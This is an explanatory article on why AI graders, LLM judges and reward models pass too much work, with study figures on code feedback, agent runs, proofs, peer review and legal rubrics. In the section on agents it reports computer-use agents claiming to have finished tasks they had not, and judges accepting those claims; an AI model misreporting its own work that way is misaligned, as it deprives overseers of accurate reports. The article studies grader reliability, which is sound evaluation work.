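# Why AI graders and reward models rarely give failing verdicts

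## What AI graders do and when a high pass rate is a fault

An AI grader is an AI system that passes, fails or scores a piece of work. The work may be a school essay, a chatbot's answer to a medical question, a code change, or the record of an AI agent's actions during a task. People used to do most of this checking, and simple programs did the rest by comparing an output with a stored answer. But people are slow and expensive, and a question like "is this explanation helpful?" has no stored answer.

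Researchers adopted AI graders quickly. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-processing conferences. Before 2023, under 1% of such papers used a language model as a grader. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the AI's grades against human ones.

Many AI graders rarely give failing verdicts, meaning judgements that work is not acceptable ("invalid", "fail", or a score below a stated pass mark). This may be because the grader is faulty or because nearly all the work is good, and the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

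### Three kinds of grader

The most familiar kind is the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to give a verdict or score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which describes the model as an expert evaluator and instructs it to give its reasoning, then rate one response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A variant adds a reference answer, which helps on factual questions that the judge may be unable to answer itself. Many prompts also include a rubric, a written statement of what each score or verdict requires.

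Another common format shows the judge two responses and asks which is better. This format cannot produce a failing verdict, because the judge has to pick a winner even when both answers are terrible. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes a related distinction between ranking pairs, which is central to collecting preferences, and scoring a single answer, which matters where the user needs a calibrated absolute judgement, as in rubric-based grading or feedback to students. Leniency, which means passing work that a trusted reference would fail or scoring it higher than the reference does, is a problem of absolute judgements.

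A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that engineers usually build one by adding a small final layer to a language model so that it produces a single value, then training it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. This training uses only the differences between scores, so a reward of 3.2 is neither a pass nor a fail until someone picks a pass mark.

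AI code reviewers read pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before merging. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three decisions a reviewer on the code-hosting site can make: "comment" leaves feedback without a verdict, "approve" signals that the change is ready to merge, and "request changes" flags problems that the author should fix first. GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot code review, reads the changed code along with relevant parts of the surrounding repository and linked discussions, then writes comments. It now accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. It comments in 71% of its reviews and posts nothing in the other 29%, leaving readers to decide whether silence means the code passed.

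### Where the verdicts go

Some verdicts count toward scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. One example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that HealthBench contains 48,562 rubric items, and that an AI grader decides whether a response meets each relevant one. These decisions add up to the model's overall score.

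The same machinery can train models. In a method called rubrics as rewards, an LLM judge marks each attempt that a model makes during training, and the marks become the reward that the training pushes upward. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give the arithmetic, which follows HealthBench's own convention. Each rubric item has a weight, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge marks each item 1 (met) or 0 (not met), and

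reward = (sum of the weights of all items marked as met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

Suppose a rubric gives +5 for advising emergency care, +3 for asking about current medication and −4 for recommending a wrong dose. An answer that advises emergency care, never asks about medication and gets the dose wrong deserves (5 − 4) ÷ 8, or 0.125. A judge that wrongly marks the dose item "not met" and the medication item "met" returns (5 + 3) ÷ 8, the maximum of 1. Both errors raise the score, so when a rubric has negative items, a lenient error can be either a "met" or a "not met".

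*Judging the Judges* (2026) tried five judges on medical and scientific tasks and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed the quality of the trained model. Plesner and colleagues agree that the choice matters, but they found that the judges closest to a trusted reference did not reliably train the best models. The small open model gpt-oss-20b agreed with their reference judges more closely than Grok 4.20 did, yet the model trained with it scored 0.37 on HealthBench, against 0.46 for the one trained with Grok. A very weak judge can still make a model worse. When LFM2 24B, which agreed poorly with the reference judges, was the judge, the smallest model they trained finished well below where it had started.

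In code review, an AI grader's verdict can help clear a change for merging. Repository administrators can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges a change. Since September 2026, every Copilot review has assessed whether the change is ready to approve, and GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the required number. This setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files.

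### Leniency, compression and the crowded middle

The term "generous grading" is often used for three patterns that need different remedies. Leniency means giving work higher scores than it deserves. Score compression means using only a narrow part of the available scale. Crowding at the middle is compression around the middle of the scale, and a grader can show it without being generous on average.

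If four pieces of work deserve 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, we can count how many pass at each of three possible pass marks.

| Grader | Scores given | Pass at 3 | Pass at 5 | Pass at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lenient by two points | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Compressed near the top | 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Crowded at the middle | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

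All four graders rank the work identically. Subtracting two points from each of the second grader's scores corrects them completely. The third grader's scores are too high and too close together, and subtracting points can't spread them out. The last grader's average is right, but it passes bad work when the pass mark is low and fails good work when the pass mark is high.

Real graders can compress the scale without being lenient. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. Every model compressed the scale. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 made up 97% of the models' scores, against 85% of the human scores. Essays that humans gave a 6 got 4.00 from the models on average, and essays that humans gave a 1 got 2.15. The models varied more in leniency. Their average scores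 ranged from 0.49 points below the human average to 0.28 above it, and 12 of the 18 were harsher than the humans. Kimi-K2.6 was off by only 0.01 points on average, so it would look accurate to anyone who checked only its average, even though it compressed the scale too.

LLMs also tended to avoid the ends of the scale when scoring medical drawings. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs 597 drawings from a test in which older people draw a clock face, and asked for a score from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The models tended to give the worst drawings a 1 and the best ones a 4. This was not visible in the usual summary figures. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings and a specialised image model did so on 91%, but the specialised model's scores covered the full range. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples,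 five for each level, did not remove the effect.

Graders that correlate about equally well with human scores can still differ widely in how high they score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) ran 12 LLM judges on 977 Brazilian essays with a scale of 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with human scores all fell between .47 and .56, but the harshest and the most generous judges differed by 219 points. Correlation cannot detect such a gap, since adding 200 points to every score leaves it unchanged. Some of the resulting errors were false fails. In the worst case, their share at a pass mark was 56%, and it dropped to 10% after Sunkavalli adjusted the scores with a sample of human-marked essays.

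The harm done by a uniform shift depends on how the verdicts are used. In a ranking of models the shift cancels, because every model gains the same amount, although the score that each developer advertises is still too high. It also cancels in some kinds of training. Plesner and colleagues used a method that compares several attempts at the same prompt, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's spread. This removes any bonus given equally to every attempt, and it also corrects for a judge that shrinks all the differences between rewards by the same proportion. But if the judge gives every attempt the same mark, there is no difference to learn from. At a merge gate the shift does not cancel, so a bad change that it lifts above the passing score goes into the product.

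### What a pass rate is made of

Four numbers describe pass-or-fail grading. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good work that the grader passes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad work that it fails. Good work that fails is a false reject, and bad work that passes is a false accept. The base rate, g, is the share of the graded work that is good. The pass rate is the share of the graded work that passes, and it is the only one of the four that you can calculate without knowing which work is good.

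Passes come from two places. Good work makes up a share g of the pile, and the grader passes a fraction TPR of it. Bad work makes up the remaining 1 − g, and the grader passes whatever part of that it does not fail, a fraction 1 − TNR. Adding the two gives

pass rate = g·TPR + (1 − g)·(1 − TNR).

For an example, take g = 92.5%, TPR = 96% and TNR = 25%, values close to what Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found for LLM judges of programming feedback. With 4,000 pieces of work the counts come out whole:

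| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 3,552 | 148 | 3,700 |
| Bad work | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Total | 3,777 | 223 | 4,000 |

The judge passes 94.4% of the work. Its verdict is right on 3,627 pieces, or 90.7%. Passing everything unread would be more accurate, since 3,700 pieces, or 92.5%, are good. Of the judge's 223 failing verdicts, only 75, or about a third, are for bad work.

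The judge can still be useful. Compared with the rubber stamp, it stops 75 bad pieces but also rejects 148 good ones, which is a fair trade if passing a bad piece does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a good one. That may well be true for medical advice or security-critical code. If more than about 14% of the work were bad, the same judge would also have higher overall accuracy than the rubber stamp.

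Rearranging the equation shows how little the judge's pass rate has to do with the quality of the work:

pass rate = (1 − TNR) + g·(TPR + TNR − 1) = 0.75 + 0.21·g.

The judge would pass 96% of the work if every piece were good and 75% if every piece were bad. If quality fell so far that only half the work was good, the pass rate would drop from 94.4% to 85.5%, and a team watching only that figure could mistake the collapse for a mild dip. Someone who knows TPR and TNR can solve the equation for g, but they can't get those two numbers from the pass rate.

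Another grader receives a different set of 4,000 pieces, of which 3,800 are good. It makes no mistakes, passing the 3,800 good pieces and failing the other 200. Its pass rate is 95%, slightly higher than the lenient judge's. Sets like this are not unusual, because people often check their work before sending it for grading, as when a programmer runs the tests before opening a pull request. Pushing this grader to fail more work would only add false rejects.

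A low pass rate isn't good evidence of rigour either. In the clock-drawing study, Zhang and colleagues treated a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so a 4 or 5 counts as a pass. (Screening tests usually call impaired cases "positive", the reverse of the usage here.) Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 99% of the drawings that deserved to fail, but it passed only 28% of those that deserved to pass. By the equation, it passed about a tenth of all the drawings, when a third deserved to pass.

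So a pass rate of 95% or 10% proves nothing by itself. Testers can tell the two 4,000-piece graders apart by giving them work already known to be bad. That sets g to zero, so the pass rate becomes 1 − TNR, the share of bad work that gets through. Out of 300 bad pieces, the lenient judge passes 225 and the accurate grader passes none. Testers also have to try the graders on good pieces, because a grader that fails everything would score perfectly on the bad ones. A random sample of ordinary work rarely contains enough bad pieces. A hundred pieces from the lenient judge's pile would include seven or eight bad ones. The judge would fail about two of them, but it could easily fail none or four by chance. Testers therefore have to collect bad work on purpose or make some by planting faults in good work.

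## How often AI judges fail bad work

Jain and colleagues took 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments, and asked 14 LLMs to write feedback that would help each student fix the mistakes. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, marking it invalid if it suggested something wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. They marked about 7.5% of it invalid. Labelling five of the six sets took around 200 hours of expert time, which helps explain why such data is scarce.

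The same 14 models then judged the feedback. Most had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%, as in the earlier worked example. A simple majority vote of all 14 was no better, with a TNR of 19.2%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate (TNR), failing 53.5% of bad work, and the lowest true positive rate (TPR), passing 83.8% of good work. On 1,000 pieces with the same mix of good and bad, it would fail about 40 of the 75 bad pieces and 150 of the 925 good ones, so about four in five of its failing verdicts would be wrong. It was among the newest of the 14 models, which range from GPT-4 to mid-2025 releases. Jain and colleagues studied only this task and left open whether judges behave the same way on others.

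Earlier work had found LLM judges lenient on much easier material. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), which shares its title with the 2026 paper on training rewards, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues had LLM judges mark answers to 400 trivia questions. The judges could see the correct answers, and human markers agreed with one another on more than 98% of verdicts. To measure leniency, the team assumed that a judge gives the right verdict some of the time and otherwise guesses "correct" with a fixed probability, which would be 0.5 for an unbiased judge. The estimated probability was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, was a strict exception at 0.19.

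Partly correct answers accounted for many of the judging errors. In a sample of wrong answers, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the required answer.

### Agents that announce success

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 judges, most of them newer, on the work of computer-use agents. These AI systems operate websites, phone apps and desktop software, and sometimes claim to have finished a task when they haven't. The team had agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempt tasks on four platforms, and kept 1,019 runs. Three annotators read every screenshot and action in each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. They labelled 43% of the runs successes and 57% failures, a much higher share of bad work than in the programming feedback. Each judge saw the last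 five screenshots and the agent's own record of its reasoning and actions, then returned "success" or "fail".

The team also selected a set of 284 hard runs, 70% of them failures by design. Most were runs on which the annotators had disagreed. The table gives the results for seven of the judges, in percent.

| Judge | TPR, all runs | TNR, all runs | TPR, hard runs | TNR, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
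| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 98.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 47.7 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 30.2 | 77.3 |

On the full set, even the most lenient judge failed a larger share of the bad work than the typical judge of programming feedback did, and the best two caught nearly nine in ten failed runs. Most judges still leaned towards passing work. False accepts outnumbered false rejects by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. In about two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task. Sun and colleagues attribute this to judges relying on the agent's own account of what it did.

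Part of that ratio comes from there being more failed runs than successful ones. Claude Opus 4.8 misjudged similar shares of each, 11% of the 579 failures and 9% of the 440 successes, which works out to about 64 false accepts and 39 false rejects.

Two judges were strict. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 119 runs, more than a quarter of the successful ones, and wrongly accepted only 45. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected about a fifth of the successful runs. A developer who used either judge to select training data would discard many good runs.

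The judges differed more on the hard runs. Qwen3-VL-30B caught 3 of the 198 failures, while GPT-5.2 caught most of them but passed fewer than a third of the successful runs. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 69.7%, the same score a judge would get by failing every run. These figures show which way each judge tends to err when the record of a run is misleading. The team chose the cases for their difficulty, so the figures don't estimate how judges perform on ordinary runs.

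Sun and colleagues also ran the judges on three older benchmarks that use programs to check each task. Agreement between judges and programs depended more on the platform than on the judge. The best judges agreed with the programs on nearly 90% of phone tasks but disagreed on roughly a quarter of desktop tasks, usually by accepting runs that the programs had marked as failures. The programs make mistakes too, so the judges may have been right to accept some of these runs.

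### Mathematical proofs

Proofs are hard to judge because they can reach a true conclusion through an invalid step. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) includes 888 AI-written proofs for university-level problems, which experts with PhD-level training labelled valid or invalid. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 96.4% of the valid proofs but failed only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94.0% of the valid proofs and failed 49.0% of the invalid ones.

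GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, was more balanced, with a TPR of 78.9% and a TNR of 73.3%. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs it had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. In those cases, the model had treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as serious errors.

These proofs were also harder to judge than average, because the team had a smaller model check each candidate several times and kept those that got mixed verdicts. Error rates would probably be lower on a random sample of proofs.

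A judge can also fail a bad proof for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if the judge's explanation matched the experts' analysis, the average true negative rate (TNR) fell by 12.3 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. So GPT-5.5 identified the real problem in only about three-quarters of the bad proofs it failed.

Models show a similar split when they award partial marks. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had humans and AI judges mark 48 of the altered solutions, each out of 7 points. Even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 awarded 2.2 points too many on average and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash awarded 0.7 too few.

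On short proofs in a simple formal style, the more common error is rejecting a correct proof. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of the correct proofs it was given. Some judges were still lenient. DeepSeek-Reasoner passed 28 of 53 faulty proofs, and o4-mini passed about 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed none, although it had passed about half of the faulty proofs in Kong and colleagues' much harder set.

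A judge can miss real flaws and also fail good work. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a small test with ten invalid and eleven valid proofs from research mathematics. The baseline judges missed the flaws in the invalid proofs and repeatedly failed valid ones over imaginary gaps and standard notation. Making such judges harsher would produce more failing verdicts but would not help them find the flaws.

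### Peer review

False accepts are harder to define in peer review, where experts often disagree about the same paper. Studies usually treat the conference's decision as the correct answer, though that decision is itself noisy. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference that had rejected 100 of them.

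Human reviewers gave the rejected papers a median rating of 4 out of 10 and the accepted papers a median of 6. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched both medians. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the rejected papers a median of 6, the same as humans gave the accepted ones. It also rated 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8, while the other two models gave no rejected paper that rating. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave lower ratings than humans did to the best papers, the 100 that the conference had chosen for talks.

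AI reviewers may be more lenient towards papers written by LLMs. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three AI reviewers gave these papers higher scores than matched papers written by people. Two human annotators then compared the papers in the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. They preferred the human-written paper in 57% of cases and the LLM-written one in 33%. The sample is small, and choosing the pairs with the largest gaps makes disagreement with humans more likely.

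Reviews that people write with AI help may also be more lenient. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of ICLR in which AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than other reviews of the same paper and raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

AI reviewers don't seem to invent many faults. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested them on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, with no planted errors, and had a panel check every problem they flagged. On the astrophysics papers, every reviewer except two open-weight systems had a false-alarm rate below 9%. On the machine-learning papers, three systems had rates between 11.5% and 22.7%. Most of the criticisms therefore had some basis, but a reviewer can raise sound criticisms and still recommend acceptance.

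### Strict judges in legal work

Several AI judges are stricter than human experts when they have detailed criteria to apply. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI judges with the majority verdict of three practising attorneys on 341 rubric items for answers to legal questions. The attorneys passed 67.7% of the items, GPT-5.4 66.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.7%.

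Their error counts convert to a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 83% for GPT-5.4, 86% and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 85% and 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 for their benchmark, partly because its errors were the most evenly balanced. Balance matters because an answer must meet every item in its rubric to count as correct, and rubrics average about nine items, so a judge that is slightly too strict on each item could fail many answers that deserve to pass. The attorneys agreed with one another on only 83.4% of items, less often than any of the three judges agreed with the majority, so some of the judges' "errors" are probably matters of opinion.

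*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a larger bias towards strictness on questions about statutes. The judge, which was given the official answer, passed 85% of the answers that human raters accepted and failed 97% of those they rejected. Many of the answers it wrongly failed were accurate but lacked detail. This is roughly the opposite of the trivia study, where judges were also given the correct answers but tended to pass incomplete ones.

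Different judges can err in opposite directions on the same task. *UDHRBench* (2026) had models decide whether AI responses violated human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's safety filter also often blocked it from judging the bad responses. An automated pipeline could easily treat these missing verdicts as passes.

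### Does a judge stay lenient from task to task?

Several judges appear in at least two of the studies of computer use, proofs and law. For six of them, the table gives the TPR and then the TNR, rounded to whole percentages.

| Judge | Computer-use runs | Mathematical proofs | Legal rubric items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 / 89 | 96 / 38 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 / 88 | 79 / 73 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 / 92 | 67 / 65 | – |
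| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 / 86 | 94 / 49 | 86 / 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 / 80 | – | 85 / 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 / 87 | – | 90 / 83 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the best-balanced judges of computer-use runs, but it failed a smaller share of bad proofs than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards passing in computer use and towards failing in law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, varied almost as much as Claude Opus 4.8, failing 99% of the clock drawings that deserved to fail but only 53.5% of the invalid programming feedback.

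A true negative rate measured on one task is weak evidence about another. The 25% from programming feedback can't be generalized to all LLM judges, and a judge with 89% on computer use may still miss bad proofs.

AI judges can be lenient even when they have a rubric or a reference answer. The judges in the trivia study had reference answers, and Gemini 3 Pro scored flawed olympiad solutions too highly even with a marking scheme. Both legal studies also supplied a rubric or a reference answer, but their judges may have been strict because the legal criteria were easier to check, since each covers one specific requirement. The studies also differ in their prompts, case selection and the strictness of their human markers, so they can't isolate the cause.

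### Are stronger models less lenient?

Weak judges are usually lenient. In the trivia study, small models leaned more strongly towards "correct", and in OSReward the least accurate judges passed nearly every successful run and about half of the failed ones. But larger models aren't necessarily stricter. Sun and colleagues found that general-purpose Qwen judges were lenient at every size from 30 billion to 397 billion parameters, while a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model the team had trained specifically for judging was not.

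OpenAI's models give some idea of how leniency has changed over time. On the full set of computer-use runs, GPT-4o, from 2024, failed 69% of the bad runs and passed 97% of the good ones. GPT-5, from August 2025, failed 88% of the bad runs but passed only 87% of the good ones, and GPT-5.2 failed 92% and passed 73%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, failed 87% and 88% of the bad runs and passed 87% and 92% of the good ones. The early gains in catching failures therefore came with many more false rejects, and the later models avoided most of those while staying almost as strict.

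Kong and colleagues compared how well models write proofs with how well they judge them, using 31 problems that appeared in both parts of their benchmark. Better proof writers failed more of the bad proofs and gave the right reasons (a rank correlation of 0.78). They also tended to pass fewer of the good ones (−0.49), so overall judging quality barely improved with proof-writing skill (0.21). The comparison covers only 11 model configurations and 91 proofs. On the full benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception. It wrote undergraduate-level proofs better than every model except GPT-5.5, but passed more than 60% of the invalid proofs it judged.

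Results for newer judges come mostly from easier tasks. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The judges only had to decide whether each of 600 answers to very difficult exam questions matched the correct answer, which they were given. On average, they were 96.5% accurate and made about 21 mistakes each.

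Whether those mistakes were false accepts or false rejects still varied a great deal. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors that were false accepts. Switching models changed this share by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 points. Changing how much the models reasoned made no difference. When judges are this accurate, leniency affects few verdicts.

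These accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff made 60 judges by combining the ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning. When at least 90% of the judges gave an answer the same verdict, the researchers treated that verdict as correct. They judged only the remaining 47 answers by hand. If nearly all the judges accepted a bad answer, the researchers would count it as good.

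*CheckerBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write programs that scan code for bugs, compares a recent AI judge with people. Claude Opus 5 and three humans independently answered the same 600 yes-or-no questions about the agents' work. The model answered yes 23 times when the human majority answered no, and no 21 times when the majority answered yes. It showed no clear lean toward yes or no on these narrow questions.

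## Why numerical scores crowd toward the top

When a judge returns a number instead of a verdict, its scores often crowd near the top of the scale, so few fall below the pass mark. This comes partly from how software reads the score out of the model and partly from the scores the model tends to give.

### From prompt to score

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical scoring prompt, in which the judge writes feedback based on a rubric and then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

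The model writes its score the way it writes everything else, one token (a short unit of text, such as a word or a digit) at a time. Where the score belongs, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and most of the probability usually falls on the digits of the scale. The software often picks the most likely digit and discards the other probabilities.

These made-up probabilities for two answers show what that discards.

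| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 5 | 4.75 |
| Answer B | 25% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 5 | 3.40 |

The weighted average multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results. For answer B,

1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.40 = 3.40.

If the software takes the most likely digit as the score, both answers get a 5, even though the model assigned a 35% probability to a 1 or a 2 for answer B. With a pass mark of 4, answer B would therefore pass, although its probability-weighted average score is below 4.

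When the likeliest score on a 1-to-5 scale is 5, taking that digit always gives a higher score than the probability-weighted average, because the remaining probability can only lie on lower scores. When the likeliest score is 1, taking it gives a lower score than the average. Taking the likeliest digit therefore adds to crowding at the top mainly for judges that often give a 5 anyway.

The averaging method goes back to G-Eval (2023), in which Yang Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade generated text. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) still uses it. Liu and colleagues did not compare averaging with taking the most likely score, but Wang, Zhang and Choi did in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). They gave four judges, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, pairs of responses in which one was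 known to be better. Averaging identified the better response more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons between the two methods.

Much of the gain came from breaking ties. When the judges scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs and Llama's on 35%. The averages still ranked the better response higher in about 70% of those ties. A finer scale did not consistently reduce ties. With 99 possible scores, GPT-4o's ties rose to 20%, while Llama's fell to 24%.

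These tests measured whether a judge ranks two responses in the right order, so they don't show that averaging makes judges give bad responses failing scores more often. Averaging can't do that if the model puts nearly all its probability on 4 and 5 for both good and bad responses.

Averaging over a judge's score probabilities also recovers less information when the judge reasons before it scores. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the typical spread of GPT-4o's probabilities on the nine-point scale was about 0.8 points when it scored immediately, but 0.3 when it wrote an explanation first, because the explanation had largely settled the score. Dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of Llama's averages on one benchmark from 73% to 79%, but changed GPT-4o's by less than one percentage point. Many newer judges reason at length before answering, so averaging their score probabilities may recover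 little.

The probabilities can also mislead. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a test on 490 pairs of answers. When the token probabilities gave one answer an average 98% chance of being better, it was better only 61% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability in its reply cut the average error from 27 percentage points to 12. So although a weighted average gives a finer-grained score, it doesn't reliably measure how likely the work is to be good.

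A pass-or-fail verdict discards even more information. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and notes that a single verdict reduces the result to one bit. A "yes" with 51% of the combined probability looks the same as one with 99%.

### Favourite scores

Judges favour different scores. Li and colleagues had five models score thousands of responses from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of them a 5. GPT-4o favoured 4, and Mistral-Small gave 4 more often than human annotators did. Because the models scored the same responses, response quality can't explain the differences between them.

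In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 models gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems scores close to 10 out of 10, and the tendency was stronger in the larger model. Two GPT-OSS models given the same task used much of the scale.

Models may give some scores more often because they are biased toward certain digits. To see how much the labels matter, Li and colleagues replaced the digits 1 to 5 with the letters E to A, and in another version listed the rubric from 5 down to 1. On their largest dataset, the letters changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores and the reversed rubric changed 24%. Reversing the rubric changed 46% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a small model. But the changes largely cancelled out, and each judge's overall distribution stayed much the same, except for Qwen3-8B's. A bias toward the digit 5 should have disappeared when letters replaced the digits,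 so the most common scores probably depend more on what each level means than on how it is written.

Attaching a score to a reference answer had a larger effect. When the prompt included a reference answer labelled with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give other answers similar scores. A reference answer labelled 5 didn't pull scores toward 5 in the same way, and usually made scoring more accurate. Li and colleagues did not establish why the judges favour particular scores.

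The endpoints of the scale also affect scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) compares an ordinary five-point scale with one running from 0.74 to 1.48. The two sets of scores don't always match after conversion to a common scale, although larger models are generally less affected. A pass mark of 80% may therefore be stricter on one scale than on another, even with the same judge and the same work.

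### Executives and job applicants

A model's habit of favouring certain scores could be harmless if the scale lets the model decide what each number means. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) removed much of that freedom by telling the model what share of people belonged at each level.

GPT-5-mini was asked to rate the 2024 performance of 501 chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The prompt gave only the names of the executive and the company. The model rated each executive separately on a scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"). About 60% received a 3, "meets expectations", and almost nobody received a 1. These ratings might be defensible, since "meets expectations" has no fixed meaning and most leaders of large companies may well deserve it.

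Rilke and Sliwka then defined each score by rank. A 5 meant that the executive was in the best fifth of the index, a 4 the next fifth, and so on down to 1 for the worst fifth. Accurate ratings would therefore put about 100 executives at each level and average 3. GPT-5-mini gave one executive a 1 (0.2%) and 17 a 2 (3.4%), and its ratings averaged 3.57. The average on the verbal scale had been 3.41, so defining the levels by rank made the ratings more generous.

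Lack of information could explain some of this. A careful rater who knows little about an executive will guess near the middle to avoid large errors, so few ratings will fall at either end of the scale. But such guesses should still average about 3. GPT-5-mini's ratings are lenient because low ones are scarcer than high ones, even though nobody can say which executives it overrated.

The researchers also presented the executives in random groups of three or five, since ranks might be easier to judge when people are rated together. The ratings spread out, but mostly upward. In groups of five, on the scale defined by rank, the share receiving a 1 rose only to 0.8%, or four executives, and the average rose to about 3.68. If a fifth of all executives belong at the bottom, a random group of five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of containing at least one of them, so about two-thirds of the roughly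 100 groups should have included a 1.

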